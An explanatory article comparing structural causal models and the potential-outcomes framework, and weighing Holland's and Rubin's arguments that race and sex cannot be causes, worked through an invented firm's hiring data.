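# Can race and sex be causes? Structural causal models and potential outcomes compared

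## What are the two frameworks, and why do race and sex trouble them?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies whether and how an outcome would change if something else were different, and how much of this researchers can learn from data. Most of its textbook problems concern actions, such as giving a drug or sending a child to a different school. For at least forty years, statisticians have argued over whether its methods apply to race and sex. These are the best-known protected attributes, characteristics on the basis of which law or ethics forbids certain kinds of differential treatment.

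People ordinarily talk about race and sex as causes. "The firm rejected her because she is a woman" has the same form as "the window broke because the ball hit it", and the complaint naturally raises the question of what the firm would have done with a man. Researchers can find out what a drug does by tossing a coin for each patient, giving the drug on heads, and comparing the two groups later, but they can't assign an applicant's sex this way.

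Being unable to run a trial does not rule out a causal claim. Ethics forbids a trial that makes people smoke, yet few conclude that smoking causes nothing. But people agree on what a smoking trial would involve, while they disagree about what a trial of sex or race would involve. That disagreement roughly matches the divide between two frameworks for writing down causal claims. The potential-outcomes framework comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, and structural causal models are mainly the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both are easiest to follow with a treatment that everyone accepts as a possible cause.

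### Potential outcomes

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their running example. A is 1 for a person who enrols and 0 for one who does not, and Y indicates whether the person finds work. Each person is a unit, which Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, defines as a physical object at a particular place and time. He defines a treatment as an action that somebody can apply to that unit or withhold from it at that time.

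Each person then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the person's outcome if they enrol, and Y(0) is their outcome if they stay out. On this view, both exist whether or not the person enrols. The effect of the programme on that person is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). This definition does not describe how the programme works.

Potential outcomes are linked to data by the consistency condition, which holds that a unit's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment it actually had, or Y = Y(A). The records therefore contain Y(1) for those who enrolled and Y(0) for those who did not, but never both for one person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one, so nobody can observe the course's effect on that child.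 Holland points out that the problem arises even with a light switch. Someone who flicks it on and off and thinks they have seen both outcomes is assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed the same. If the bulb had been flickering all evening, the inference would be unreliable.

Statisticians get around this problem by estimating the average effect instead of each individual's effect. The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over the whole population. It equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so a study can use different people to estimate each mean. The average effect is then the study's estimand, the precisely defined quantity that the study sets out to estimate.

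Comparing people who enrol with people who stay out can give a misleading estimate of the programme's effect, depending on who enrols. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population is motivated. Motivated people find work with probability 0.7 if they stay out of the programme and 0.8 if they enrol. For everyone else the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the programme adds 0.10 to each person's chances. But 80% of the motivated enrol, compared with 20% of the others. Four in five of those who enrol are therefore motivated, and the share who find work is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Among those who stay out, only one in five is motivated, and the share is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The raw difference is 0.34, more than three times the true effect.

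Holland showed that when the effect is the same for everybody, the raw difference equals the true effect plus the gap there would have been between the two groups if nobody had enrolled. Without the programme, the enrollers would have found work at a rate of 0.62 and the others at 0.38, a gap of 0.24. Adding the true effect of 0.10 gives the raw difference of 0.34.

Random assignment removes that second term. A coin lands heads as often for the motivated as for the unmotivated, so treatment is independent of the potential outcomes and the raw difference is, up to chance, the average effect. Without a coin, researchers fall back on an assumption called ignorability: among people who are alike on some recorded characteristics L, who gets the treatment is as good as random. They also need every kind of person to have some chance of each treatment. Then they can compare like with like and average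 the results:

average effect = the mean over L of { E[Y | A = 1, L] − E[Y | A = 0, L] }

With motivation as L, the comparison gives 0.8 − 0.7 among the motivated and 0.4 − 0.3 among the others, so the answer is 0.10, which is correct. Data cannot confirm ignorability, because it concerns outcomes that nobody saw. Rubin advises treating observational data as the product of a randomised experiment whose assignment rules are lost, and starting by working out what that experiment was.

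All this also rests on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), part of which is that each treatment has only one version. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a 2012 paper on SUTVA, illustrates a failure with bicycle riding. Suppose a study finds that riding has a large benefit because most of its rides went over hills, and an organiser who does not know this sets up rides on flat ground. The benefit will not appear, because "riding a bicycle" covered two treatments. Wang and colleagues give obesity as the classic example of an ill-defined treatment.

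The other part of SUTVA is that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Vaccines break this rule, since my neighbour's injection protects me. Official decisions about people may break it too. The running example in Leavitt's *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) is how a defendant's race affects a prosecutor's charging decision, and Leavitt has to assume that the charge in one case does not depend on the other files the same prosecutor reads.

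### Structural causal models

Pearl's approach begins with the mechanism that the potential-outcomes definition leaves out. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved noise. For the training programme, with L for motivation:

L = f_L(ε_L)

A = f_A(L, ε_A)

Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

The noise terms, ε, stand for everything the modeller leaves out. In the most common version, these terms are independent of one another, which amounts to assuming that no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once. The equations define a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here the arrows are L → A, L → Y and A → Y. Leaving out an arrow between two variables means assuming that neither has a direct effect on the other.

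These look like ordinary regression equations, but they also specify what happens when somebody intervenes. The do-operator, written do(A = 1), sets A to 1 by replacing A's equation and leaving every other equation as it was. Motivation still helps people find work, but it no longer affects who gets the training. In the invented population, do(A = 1) gives an employment rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 and do(A = 0) gives 0.50, so the true effect is 0.10. The observed rates were 0.72 among those who enrolled and 0.38 among those who did not. For a treatment like this one, the two frameworks give the same average effect.

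The operation makes sense only if one variable can change without altering how the others work, a requirement called modularity. Modularity can fail in ordinary cases. Wang and colleagues mention that giving a treatment may change a patient's behaviour or the way someone measures the outcome, in which case the intervention changes f_Y.

An SCM also yields answers about a single past case. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. On average it makes no difference what the player guesses, since heads and tails each win half the time. But suppose the player guessed heads and lost. What would have happened with the other guess? The calculation has three steps:

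1. Update the noise. The player lost on heads, so the coin must have landed tails.
2. Change the equation. Set the guess to tails.
3. Predict. With that coin and that guess, the player wins $10,000.

So the effect of the guess is zero for the population and $10,000 for this player on this toss. Complaints of discrimination are often about individual effects too. "The firm would have hired her if she had been a man" is about one applicant and one decision the firm has already made. Such claims usually need stronger assumptions than claims about averages, and Wang and colleagues warn that even a randomised trial cannot test many of them.

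The graph also shows which other variables a researcher should hold fixed. Motivation is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and ignoring it led to the wrong answer of 0.34. A mediator is a variable through which the cause acts. If the programme helps because it ends with a certificate that employers like, the certificate is a mediator, and a researcher who compares only people with the same certificate status misses part of the programme's effect. Mediators are one kind of post-treatment variable, meaning a variable settled after the treatment and possibly affected by it. Answers to a satisfaction survey at the end of the programme are another kind, even if they have no effect on employment. Adjusting for a post-treatment variable can distort the estimate even when that variable is not a mediator.

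A training programme has a start date that separates what comes before treatment from what comes after, but few variables come before a person's sex. Schooling, work experience and test scores all come later, so most of what an analyst would instinctively hold fixed when comparing men and women is a post-treatment variable.

### Origins, and the step to attributes

The potential outcomes framework goes back to an essay that Neyman published in Polish in 1923, translated into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). Neyman imagined one urn for each variety of crop. Each urn held one ball per plot of land, marked with the yield that variety would give there, and drawing a plot's ball from one urn removed that plot's balls from all the others. Accounts differ on how widely the idea was used. According to *Methods in causal inference.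 Part 2*, a 2024 survey, it went largely unnoticed until the 1970s, while Rubin describes potential outcomes as common in work on randomised experiments from Neyman onwards. In 1974 Rubin applied them to studies without randomisation. The structural framework goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 published a method for measuring influence along each path of a diagram, and to economists of the 1940s who wrote systems of equations for whole markets. Pearl built on both, and in 1995 set out rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph. James Robins, a co-author of the Wang paper, had used a different notation for the same replacement operation in 1986.

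In Neyman's setup, an experimenter decides which variety to sow on which plot. Rubin likewise defined a treatment as something that somebody can start or withhold. Holland applied this definition to people, arguing that schooling can be a cause of a student's test score, "whereas the student's race or gender cannot", because the student could have had different schooling. The slogan "no causation without manipulation" sums up this position.

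Pearl's notation does not require a cause to be something we could manipulate. Anyone who has written an equation for sex can replace it with one that sets sex to "male". In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens draws a similar contrast. He notes that defining potential outcomes by reference to a manipulation makes statements about the effects of race or gender difficult, while Pearl holds that causal effects are well defined without one. But Wang and colleagues note that structural models typically assume that an intervention on every variable in them is well defined, and the two camps disagree about whether this is true of sex.

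### An invented firm

An example helps distinguish the arguments. A firm receives applications from men (A = 0) and women (A = 1). Some applicants hold a technical degree (M = 1) and some do not (M = 0). The firm either hires an applicant (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0).

| | Men (A = 0) | Women (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a technical degree | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of hiring, with the degree | 0.5 | 0.3 |
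| Probability of hiring, without the degree | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To get the overall hiring rate for each sex, we weight each hiring probability by the share of that sex's applicants it applies to. The rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 for men and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16 for women, a gap of 0.22 in the men's favour.

The SCM for the firm has three equations, A = f_A(ε_A), M = f_M(A, ε_M) and Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y), and three arrows, A → M, A → Y and M → Y. The degree is a mediator, not a confounder, because it comes after sex and men hold it more often. The example assumes that there are no hidden common causes, such as family wealth that both pays for the degree and gets the applicant an introduction to the boss. It also assumes that the firm has enough jobs that hiring one applicant doesn't take a place from another. Real firms don't meet these assumptions, but under them any remaining disagreement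 about the 0.22 is about concepts.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

"The effect of being a woman on getting hired" may not be well defined. For someone who stayed out of the training programme, Y(1) is the outcome if that person had enrolled, which is clear enough. For a woman whom the firm rejected, Y(0) would be the firm's decision if she were a man, and it is unclear who that man is. He might have her current qualifications, or the ones he would have gained growing up as a boy in a population where boys end up with technical degrees twice as often as girls. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says in a footnote that changing someone's race would arguably make them a different person. If that is also true of sex, there may be no fact about what would have happened to her if she were a man.

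Even when an effect is clearly defined, the data may not determine its value. Statisticians say that an effect is identified when the observable data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. In the invented firm, identification rests largely on the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. A real firm's records might omit grades or cover only people who applied, and then two analysts could agree on every definition and still be unable to tell from the records which of several possible values is correct.

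The remaining question is whether the number measures discrimination. Someone could accept that being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of a job at this firm by 0.22 and still dispute how much of that is the firm's doing, given that half as many women arrive with the degree. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They doubt that sex is an individual trait which a modeller can detach from the rest of a person's social life and treat as the modular cause of separate "effects". If they are right, the arrow from A to M in the firm's graph is already a mistake, and a better estimate of the 0.22 would not help determine whether the firm had treated women unjustly.

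## Are the two frameworks mathematically the same?

Statisticians usually say that the two frameworks are mathematically the same. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems in causal inference, calls structural equations formally equivalent to potential outcomes "under some common assumptions". Pearl made the stronger claim that a theorem in one framework is a theorem in the other. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) examines in what sense this is true. The answer matters for race and sex because, if the mathematics is the same, an analyst who computes the effect of being a woman and one who denies that such an effect exists must be disagreeing about something else.

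### How equations produce potential outcomes

In the model of the invented firm, A is sex (1 for women), M the technical degree and Y the hiring decision. To find Y(a), apply do(A = a), leave the noise alone, and solve the two equations that remain:

M(a) = f_M(a, ε_M)

Y(a) = f_Y(a, M(a), ε_Y)

The potential outcome Y(a) is the solution for Y in the altered model. The noise values distinguish applicants of the same sex from one another, and they play the same role as the unit in the potential-outcomes framework.

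Suppose each noise term is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an applicant has the degree, or is hired, when the corresponding draw is below the probability of that outcome. A woman with ε_M = 0.45 and ε_Y = 0.25 lacks the degree, because 0.45 is above women's probability of having one, 0.3. The firm rejects her, because 0.25 is above the probability of hiring a woman without a degree, 0.1. If A is set to 0 and her draws stay the same, she has the degree, because men's probability of having one is 0.6, and the firm hires her, because the probability of hiring a man with a degree is 0.5. Her potential outcomes are therefore Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1. Averaging each potential outcome over all possible draws gives the hiring rates of 0.16 for women and 0.38 for men.

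The same method works for two variables at once. Write Y(a, m) for the decision when sex is a and the degree is m. For this applicant Y(0, 1) and Y(1, 1) are both 1, while Y(0, 0) and Y(1, 0) are both 0, so she would get the job only if she had the degree, whether she were a man or a woman.

### The rules that the equations impose

Anyone can write a table of potential outcomes by hand, but an SCM cannot generate every table. The ones it generates obey three rules.

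Effectiveness means that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. In symbols, X(x, w) = x, where w is the value to which any other variables are set. If somebody sets the applicant's degree to 1, she has a degree. Researchers who use potential outcomes also assume this. When patients in a trial don't take the pills as instructed, the researchers treat the instruction and the taking of the pills as separate variables, and effectiveness then holds for the instruction.

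Composition means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. If W(x) = w, then Y(x, w) = Y(x). As a woman the applicant has no degree, so M(1) = 0, and setting her sex to female and her degree to 0 leads to the same rejection as setting her sex alone: Y(1, 0) = Y(1) = 0. The consistency condition is the special case where nobody has set anything beforehand. (Consistency is therefore a theorem about SCMs, while users of potential outcomes have to assume it.)

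Reversibility is about variables that influence each other. If Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, then Y(x) = y. Suppose a firm would pay $20 an hour if it had to employ 50 people, and would employ 50 people if it had to pay $20 an hour. Reversibility then implies that the firm pays $20 an hour if neither number is imposed.

In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, Galles and Pearl (1998) proved that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for models without feedback, where no variable affects itself through a loop. This means that both rules hold in every such model, and that anything true of all such models follows from them. They also compared their rules with the theory of the philosopher David Lewis, on which "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B is true in the closest possible world where A is true. Composition and effectiveness hold on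 Lewis's theory, but reversibility does not.

Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), found two limitations in the completeness proof. It assumed a fixed causal order of the variables, given in advance, and its formal language had no words for "or" and "not", which are needed to state two of the background axioms, that a variable has some value and that it never has two. Halpern fixed this and extended the result to three classes of model. For models without feedback, the axioms are the rules of ordinary logic, those two background axioms, effectiveness, composition, and a ban on loops of influence of any length. Reversibility follows from these axioms. For models that have feedback but always a single solution, reversibility replaces the ban on loops. One example is X = Y and Y = −X, where both variables can be −1, 0 or 1. Each depends on the other, yet the only solution is X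 = 0, Y = 0, and setting X to 1 makes Y equal to −1. The widest class allows several solutions or none, as when supply and demand have more than one equilibrium, and it needs a richer language.

Graphs for race and sex rarely include feedback into the attribute, since a firm's decision does not change the sex an applicant was born with. For these graphs, Pearl's equations add no rule for reasoning about counterfactuals that a follower of Lewis would reject.

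### When a table of potential outcomes fits an SCM

Ibeling and Icard put both frameworks into the same formal terms. They define a Rubin causal model as a set of units with a probability for each, a set of variables, a list of the potential outcomes that exist, and the value of each listed outcome for each unit. An SCM represents such a model when it yields the same probabilities for the listed outcomes.

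They prove, assuming effectiveness throughout, that an SCM can represent a Rubin model exactly when it is possible to fill in all the model's missing potential outcomes without violating composition or reversibility. Under those conditions, the two frameworks describe the same set of possible probabilities for counterfactuals, which is the best reading of Pearl's claim. Without them, Rubin models are more general.

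A table can obey the rules in every entry it has and still be impossible to complete. Ibeling and Icard build an example from trials in which some people ignore their instructions. The standard method estimates the treatment's effect on those who do as they are told, by dividing the effect of the instructions on the outcome by their effect on who takes the treatment. Its textbook assumptions are that nobody does the opposite of what they are told and that instructions affect the outcome only through the treatment. In the example both assumptions hold and the method gives 0.5, but the true effect can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. This happens because some people would recover if somebody set only their treatment, but not if somebody set both their treatment and their instructions, whatever the instructions were. Such a person must have had some instructions in the first case, so composition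 fails as soon as anyone fills in what they were. Researchers who trust the standard method are assuming something like composition, even if they have never used a causal graph.

Ibeling and Icard argue that composition can fail in real life when a variable lumps together things that differ. Suppose a man takes 300 mg of aspirin and still has a headache, though 600 mg would have cured it. If the record has only "aspirin" or "no aspirin", and the only potential outcome listed is the result of 600 mg, then he took aspirin and has a headache, but his potential outcome under "aspirin" is no headache. This violates consistency. Listing the result of 300 mg as well doesn't help, because "aspirin" would then have to both cure and not cure him, so its potential outcome would be undefined.

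They prove that every failure has this form. For any Rubin model, there is a finer-grained model that an SCM can represent and that turns into the original when some of its values are merged. In this sense, every Rubin model is an abstraction of a representable one. This also explains the "one version of each treatment" part of SUTVA, which is the condition for merging the aspirin doses safely. But the finer model in the proof has a separate copy of each variable for every intervention on the list, plus one for no intervention. These copies are bookkeeping devices and need not match anything as tangible as a dose. So someone who suspects that "race" lumps together several causes, as some constructivists do, will not learn from the theorem what those causes are.

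### Same data, different counterfactuals

An SCM that can represent a Rubin model is not necessarily the right one. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, asks whether an SCM and a Rubin model that fit the same observations must also agree on their counterfactuals.

The two frameworks need not be mathematically the same if the Rubin model satisfies only consistency. Consistency fixes each person's potential outcome under the treatment they received, but it doesn't constrain the other potential outcome. For a woman whom the firm rejected, the records give Y(1) = 0 and are compatible with any value of Y(0). Adding ignorability and the condition that every kind of person has some chance of each treatment still doesn't guarantee that the frameworks are the same.

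De Lara's main example is about gender and hiring, this time with T = 1 for men. Work experience is X = αT + U_X, where U_X is a person's unobserved merit or effort, and an applicant's score is Y = X + βT + U_Y. An analyst who uses the do-operator changes T and lets experience change with it, so the effect of being a man is α + β. Another analyst posits potential outcomes, assumes that they are independent of gender among people with the same experience, and so compares men and women with equal experience and gets β. With α = 2 and β = 1, the effects are 3 and 1. If recruiters exactly offset women's lost experience, so that β = −2, the first analyst finds no effect and the second finds that being a man lowers the score by two points.

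The same thing happens with the invented firm. Replacing the equation for sex gives a gap of 0.22 in the men's favour. Suppose half the applicants are women, so that 45% of all applicants have the degree. If an analyst uses the same data on the same applicants but treats the degree as the characteristic L in the formula for the average effect, the gap is 0.2 among those with the degree and 0.1 among those without, and the average is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.145.

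De Lara proves that this cannot happen under three conditions: the outcome affects neither the treatment nor the covariates, no hidden cause connects the outcome to either, and the treatment affects none of the covariates. Each potential outcome then has the same distribution in both models, so all average effects agree. A clinical trial meets the last condition if its covariates are characteristics recorded at the start. When the treatment is sex, that condition rules out adjusting for the degree or for experience. In the invented firm, an analyst who adjusts for nothing gets 0.22 in either framework.

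Even then, the agreement covers only one potential outcome at a time. In another of De Lara's examples, a fair coin decides the treatment and the outcome is Y = T + X + U_Y, where U_Y has a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. In the SCM, the treatment adds exactly 1 to everybody's outcome. De Lara then writes down different potential outcomes that fit the same data and satisfy ignorability. Their average effect is still 1, but the effect varies so much that the treatment makes about three people in ten worse off. No trial could distinguish between the two models. They may differ on questions about individuals, such as what would have happened in a rejected applicant's own case.

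A defender of Pearl can reply that the equivalence still holds because the second analyst chose the wrong potential outcomes, and Y(a) ought to mean the solution of the altered equations. De Lara doesn't deny that one may define it that way, and proves that any Rubin model of this simple kind has some SCM that matches it. But the definition is a choice, and the matching SCM may have the wrong causal arrows. Pearl's framework can also produce the number 0.145, by setting sex only where it appears in the equation for hiring while everyone keeps the degree they have. De Lara mostly objects to surveys of fairness research that use one notation for both quantities and cite the equivalence to justify it, and the objection seems fair.

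### The rule against race and sex is not in the axioms

The axioms don't distinguish variables that someone could change from variables that no one could. In an SCM, effectiveness and composition apply to every variable that has an equation. The proofs would still hold if A stood for "human or oak tree", and the model would still output the decision that the firm would make if the applicant were an oak.

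In a Rubin model, the principle of "no causation without manipulation" limits which potential outcomes are listed. An analyst who follows Holland would list the firm's decision with and without the degree, but not its decision for each sex. The SCM for the firm still represents that shorter list. It also includes outcomes under other interventions, such as changing sex, but the comparison ignores them. For this reason Ibeling and Icard call the question of which variables may be intervened on methodologically important but "theoretically inessential". De Lara likewise finds no formal constraint on what can be a treatment in a Rubin model. A graph also doesn't show which variables can be changed. De Lara notes that height is hard to change but has an arrow into it from sex, while chocolate consumption is easy to change and may have no arrow into it.

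The ban on race and sex as causes is therefore a rule of interpretation that Holland and Rubin add to the mathematics. It concerns whether Y(0), written for a woman, refers to anything. Holland's followers cannot claim that the algebra of potential outcomes forbids an effect of sex. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, credits structural equations with giving counterfactuals a coherent mathematical foundation, but coherence here means only that the rules don't contradict each other. The rules are also consistent in the oak tree example, so their consistency doesn't show that Y(0) refers to anything for a woman.

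An SCM user who agrees with Holland can build that view into the model. Halpern's interventions apply only to endogenous variables, those with equations of their own, so one could make sex exogenous, meaning that the model takes it as given. Some versions of the framework also restrict which interventions are allowed. A newer proposal, *Counterfactual spaces* (2026), separates interventions from counterfactuals altogether by giving each "world" its own set of variables and defining probabilities over several worlds together. In principle, that would let someone compare a world where an applicant is a woman with one where the applicant is a man without implying that anybody intervened, though it would not settle whether the two are the same person.

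Manipulation can be built into a formalism, as in the statistician Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach. Wang and colleagues describe this approach as defining causality through relations among decisions, observations and consequences, without counterfactuals. It has no obvious place for a characteristic that nobody decides.

### What an analyst has to write down

Where the frameworks do differ in practice is in what an analyst must commit to before computing anything. For the effect of sex on hiring, the requirements look like this:

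| | Structural causal model | Potential-outcomes framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Variables, a graph, and an equation for each variable | Units, a treatment, and an outcome for each value of the treatment |
| How sex enters | As a variable with its own equation and an arrow to everything it directly affects | As a treatment with a time of assignment and an assignment mechanism |
| Assumption about hidden causes | The noise terms are independent | Ignorability, given characteristics settled before the assignment |
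| Scope | All the effects in the model | The effect of this treatment |

The assignment mechanism is the process, random or not, that determines which units get which treatment. In a randomized trial, it is a chance procedure such as a coin flip.

Each framework can express assumptions that are hard to express in the other. A graph cannot express the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, since an arrow shows only that one variable affects another. Ordinary statements about individual units' potential outcomes cannot express the independence of two noise terms, which is a claim about probabilities. A graph with independent noise also commits the analyst to assumptions about every arrow, including those that have no bearing on the effect in question, whereas ignorability concerns one treatment and one outcome.

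The time of assignment is the item that causes trouble for sex. If assignment happens at conception, the only characteristics settled beforehand are facts about the parents and their circumstances. The degree is then one of the results, and the effect for the invented firm is 0.22. If assignment happens when the application arrives, the degree is already settled, so the analyst can adjust for it and gets 0.145. But then somebody has to describe an event that turns a woman with a finished CV into a man with the same CV. (Changing what the firm believes about her sex is easier to picture, but that is a different treatment.)

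An SCM user can also calculate either number, by replacing the equation for sex or by changing sex only in the equation for hiring. Neither operation requires the user to specify when the change happens.

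## Why did Holland and Rubin deny that race and sex are causes?

Neither framework's mathematics rules out an effect of sex, so Holland and Rubin needed other grounds for rejecting one. They published these arguments piecemeal over nearly thirty years. *Causality*, a textbook account of potential outcomes, traces the dictum "no causation without manipulation" to a 1975 paper by Rubin. Holland printed it in capitals in 1986 and recalled it as a motto he and Rubin had once made up together. In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) applied the same thinking to race and argued that it is a mistake to read the race coefficient in a regression as an effect.

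### The argument in steps

Holland models all causal claims on the randomised experiment. Each unit in an experiment receives one treatment but could have received another, so Holland calls it "potentially exposable" to both. The experiment only has to be possible in principle, even if ethics or expense prevents anyone from running it.

In the 1986 paper, Holland applies this test to three explanations of a student's exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" passes, since it means that she would have done less well without coaching, and she could have gone without it. "She did well because she is a woman" fails. Holland thinks it can only mean that women did better than men on the exam, which is an association across a population. He is undecided about the third explanation, that she did well because she studied, since nobody can make a person study voluntarily, and counting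 the hours she studied only records another fact about her.

Behind these verdicts is a distinction between what happens to a unit and what a unit is like. The online methods notes *Causes* reproduce Holland's 2003 wording, in which causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". With race or sex as the supposed cause, the argument runs as follows:

1. The effect of a cause on a unit is the difference between two outcomes of that same unit, Y(1) − Y(0).
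2. Both outcomes exist only if the unit could have undergone either treatment.
3. Race and sex are attributes, and a unit with a different value of an attribute would "no longer be the same unit".
4. So when the supposed cause is race or sex, no person has both a Y(1) and a Y(0), and there is no effect. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Every cause has an effect of this kind.
6. So race and sex are not causes. (From 4 and 5.)

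Holland's closing summary contains what looks like a shorter proof, but it assumes premise 3 and adds nothing to it. He points out that an attribute is a function that gives each person one value. We can therefore define an outcome under "female" for the women and an outcome under "male" for the men, but never both for the same person. Yet a treatment indicator is also a function. Each student either had coaching or did not, and Holland still gives every student two potential outcomes. The difference is his claim that a coached student could have gone uncoached, while a woman could not have been a man.

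He also admits that it can be hard to tell attributes from treatments. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might merely be a sign of genetic differences that were related to lung cancer. His critics answered that heavier smokers got more cancer and that people who quit got less. Holland sees those answers as ways of showing that smoking can be a cause, because people can smoke more or less and can stop. In the same paper, he assumes without argument that race and gender are attributes.

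### Different objections under one slogan

People who cite "no causation without manipulation" to argue that race and sex are not causes may be making any of three objections, and some of these could be right even if others are wrong.

Premise 3 is about identity. If being a woman is essential to a particular woman, "had she been a man" describes no possible version of her, however much detail is added. Holland still held this view in 2003. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, quotes him as writing that, since he is White, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

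Rubin objects that the idea of changing someone's sex is ambiguous. In a passage reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell*, he imagines a girl "converted to a boy" and asks what that means. It could mean an operation at birth, large doses of hormones at puberty, or dressing as a boy from the age of two. These could lead to quite different lives, and unless they all lead to the same outcome, SUTVA's condition that a treatment has only one version fails. In 1986 he similarly argued that the problem is ill defined unless researchers can conceive of gender as two alternative treatments, according to a passage in The Incidental Economist's *Methods*.

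This objection conflicts with the one about identity. All three of Rubin's procedures could be performed on the same girl, so he grants that she would still be the same girl after the change and objects that nobody has specified it. Specifying the change would also remove the ambiguity, and Rubin goes on to write that there can still be well-defined studies of the effects of gender. Yet people often take ambiguity to be the objection that Rubin and Holland share. Hainmueller, in *Causation and Manipulation II*, explains that for Rubin and Holland the effect of gender makes no sense because it is unclear which manipulation is meant.

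The philosopher James Woodward finds the same ambiguity in claims about hiring. In *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists several experiments that could be meant by the claim that being female causes a person to suffer discrimination. One changes the applicant's sex by surgery and leaves her qualifications alone. Another changes what the employer believes about her. Another changes law and custom to end biased practices, then checks whether the gap between men and women shrinks. Woodward says Holland prefers this last meaning. Woodward thinks it is legitimate but sees no reason to call it the only one.

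The last objection is about timing. When the treatment is race or sex, nearly everything researchers record about a person is a post-treatment variable. This is why the invented firm has two figures, 0.22 if the technical degree counts as a result of sex and 0.145 if the analyst holds it fixed. Unlike the other two objections, this one doesn't imply that the effect is missing or vague, only that the usual methods for estimating it have few pre-treatment variables to use.

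This argument also applies more strongly to race than to sex. Whether a sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome is a matter of chance, so the parents of boys and the parents of girls are much alike. A child's race depends on the parents, whose wealth and neighbourhood also shape the child's prospects, and an analyst has to decide whether those circumstances come before race or are part of it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) discusses Holland's point about manipulability and adds that the near-immutability of a person's race, which frustrates researchers, is necessary for a racial hierarchy to exist.

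### What Holland would study instead

Holland proposed that causal studies should still include race, by examining its statistical interaction with variables that are causes. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. He illustrated this with a study of tests that researchers had designed to shift the scores of Black and White test takers.

In an invented example of such a study, a coin toss gives each person one of two versions of a test. Black test takers average 52 on version A and 46 on version B, while White test takers average 60 and 58. Each person could have taken either version, so the version is a proper treatment. Taking A instead of B adds 6 points for Black test takers and 2 for White ones. The difference of 4 points is the interaction, which can be estimated without imagining a change in anyone's race. It equals the change in the gap between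 the groups, from 12 points on version B to 8 on version A.

Some medical research already takes this approach. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, cite the committee that reviewed the evidence for the UK's guidelines on safe drinking. It looked at the effects of alcohol on men and women separately and concluded that the limits should be the same for both. The committee compared alcohol's effects across genders without treating gender as a cause.

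The proposal works less well for discrimination, because the result depends on which treatment the researcher picks. In the invented firm, the technical degree raises a man's chance of getting the job from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3, and a woman's from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2, so sex interacts with the degree. If the firm instead hired women with the degree at a rate of 0.4, the gain would be 0.3 for both sexes and the interaction would be zero. The firm would still hire men more often than equally qualified women, with or without the degree, but a researcher who studied only the interaction with the degree would miss that disparity.

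Woodward attributes to Holland an experiment that would measure discrimination without treating sex as a cause. The treatment is abolishing the firm's biased practices. Its effect would differ between men and women, and that interaction would measure the discrimination. But to design the experiment, the researcher must already know which practices are biased.

### Marcellesi: two premises and an explanation

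Marcellesi reconstructs the argument in much the same steps but rejects premise 3, that nobody could have been of another race, and premise 5, that every cause has a defined effect on units.

Marcellesi argues against premise 5 using one of Holland's own examples. Holland found it difficult to conceive of achievement in primary school as a treatment, and concluded that it cannot be a cause of a pupil's choice of secondary school. Marcellesi replies that how well a child does at primary school surely affects which secondary school she goes to, if only because it affects which schools admit her. If a framework can't treat achievement as a cause, it leaves out some genuine causes. Social scientists also have methods that do not define effects by counterfactuals, such as Charles Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis.

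Holland could reply, as he says in his 1986 paper, that he is discussing only one sense of "cause", close to what Aristotle called the efficient cause. Premise 5 would then be a definition, which no example can refute. But this reply greatly weakens the conclusion, from "race is not a cause" to "race has no effect of the kind that experiments measure". That weaker claim gives little support to Holland's 2003 remark that attributing cause to race is "merely confusing and unhelpful".

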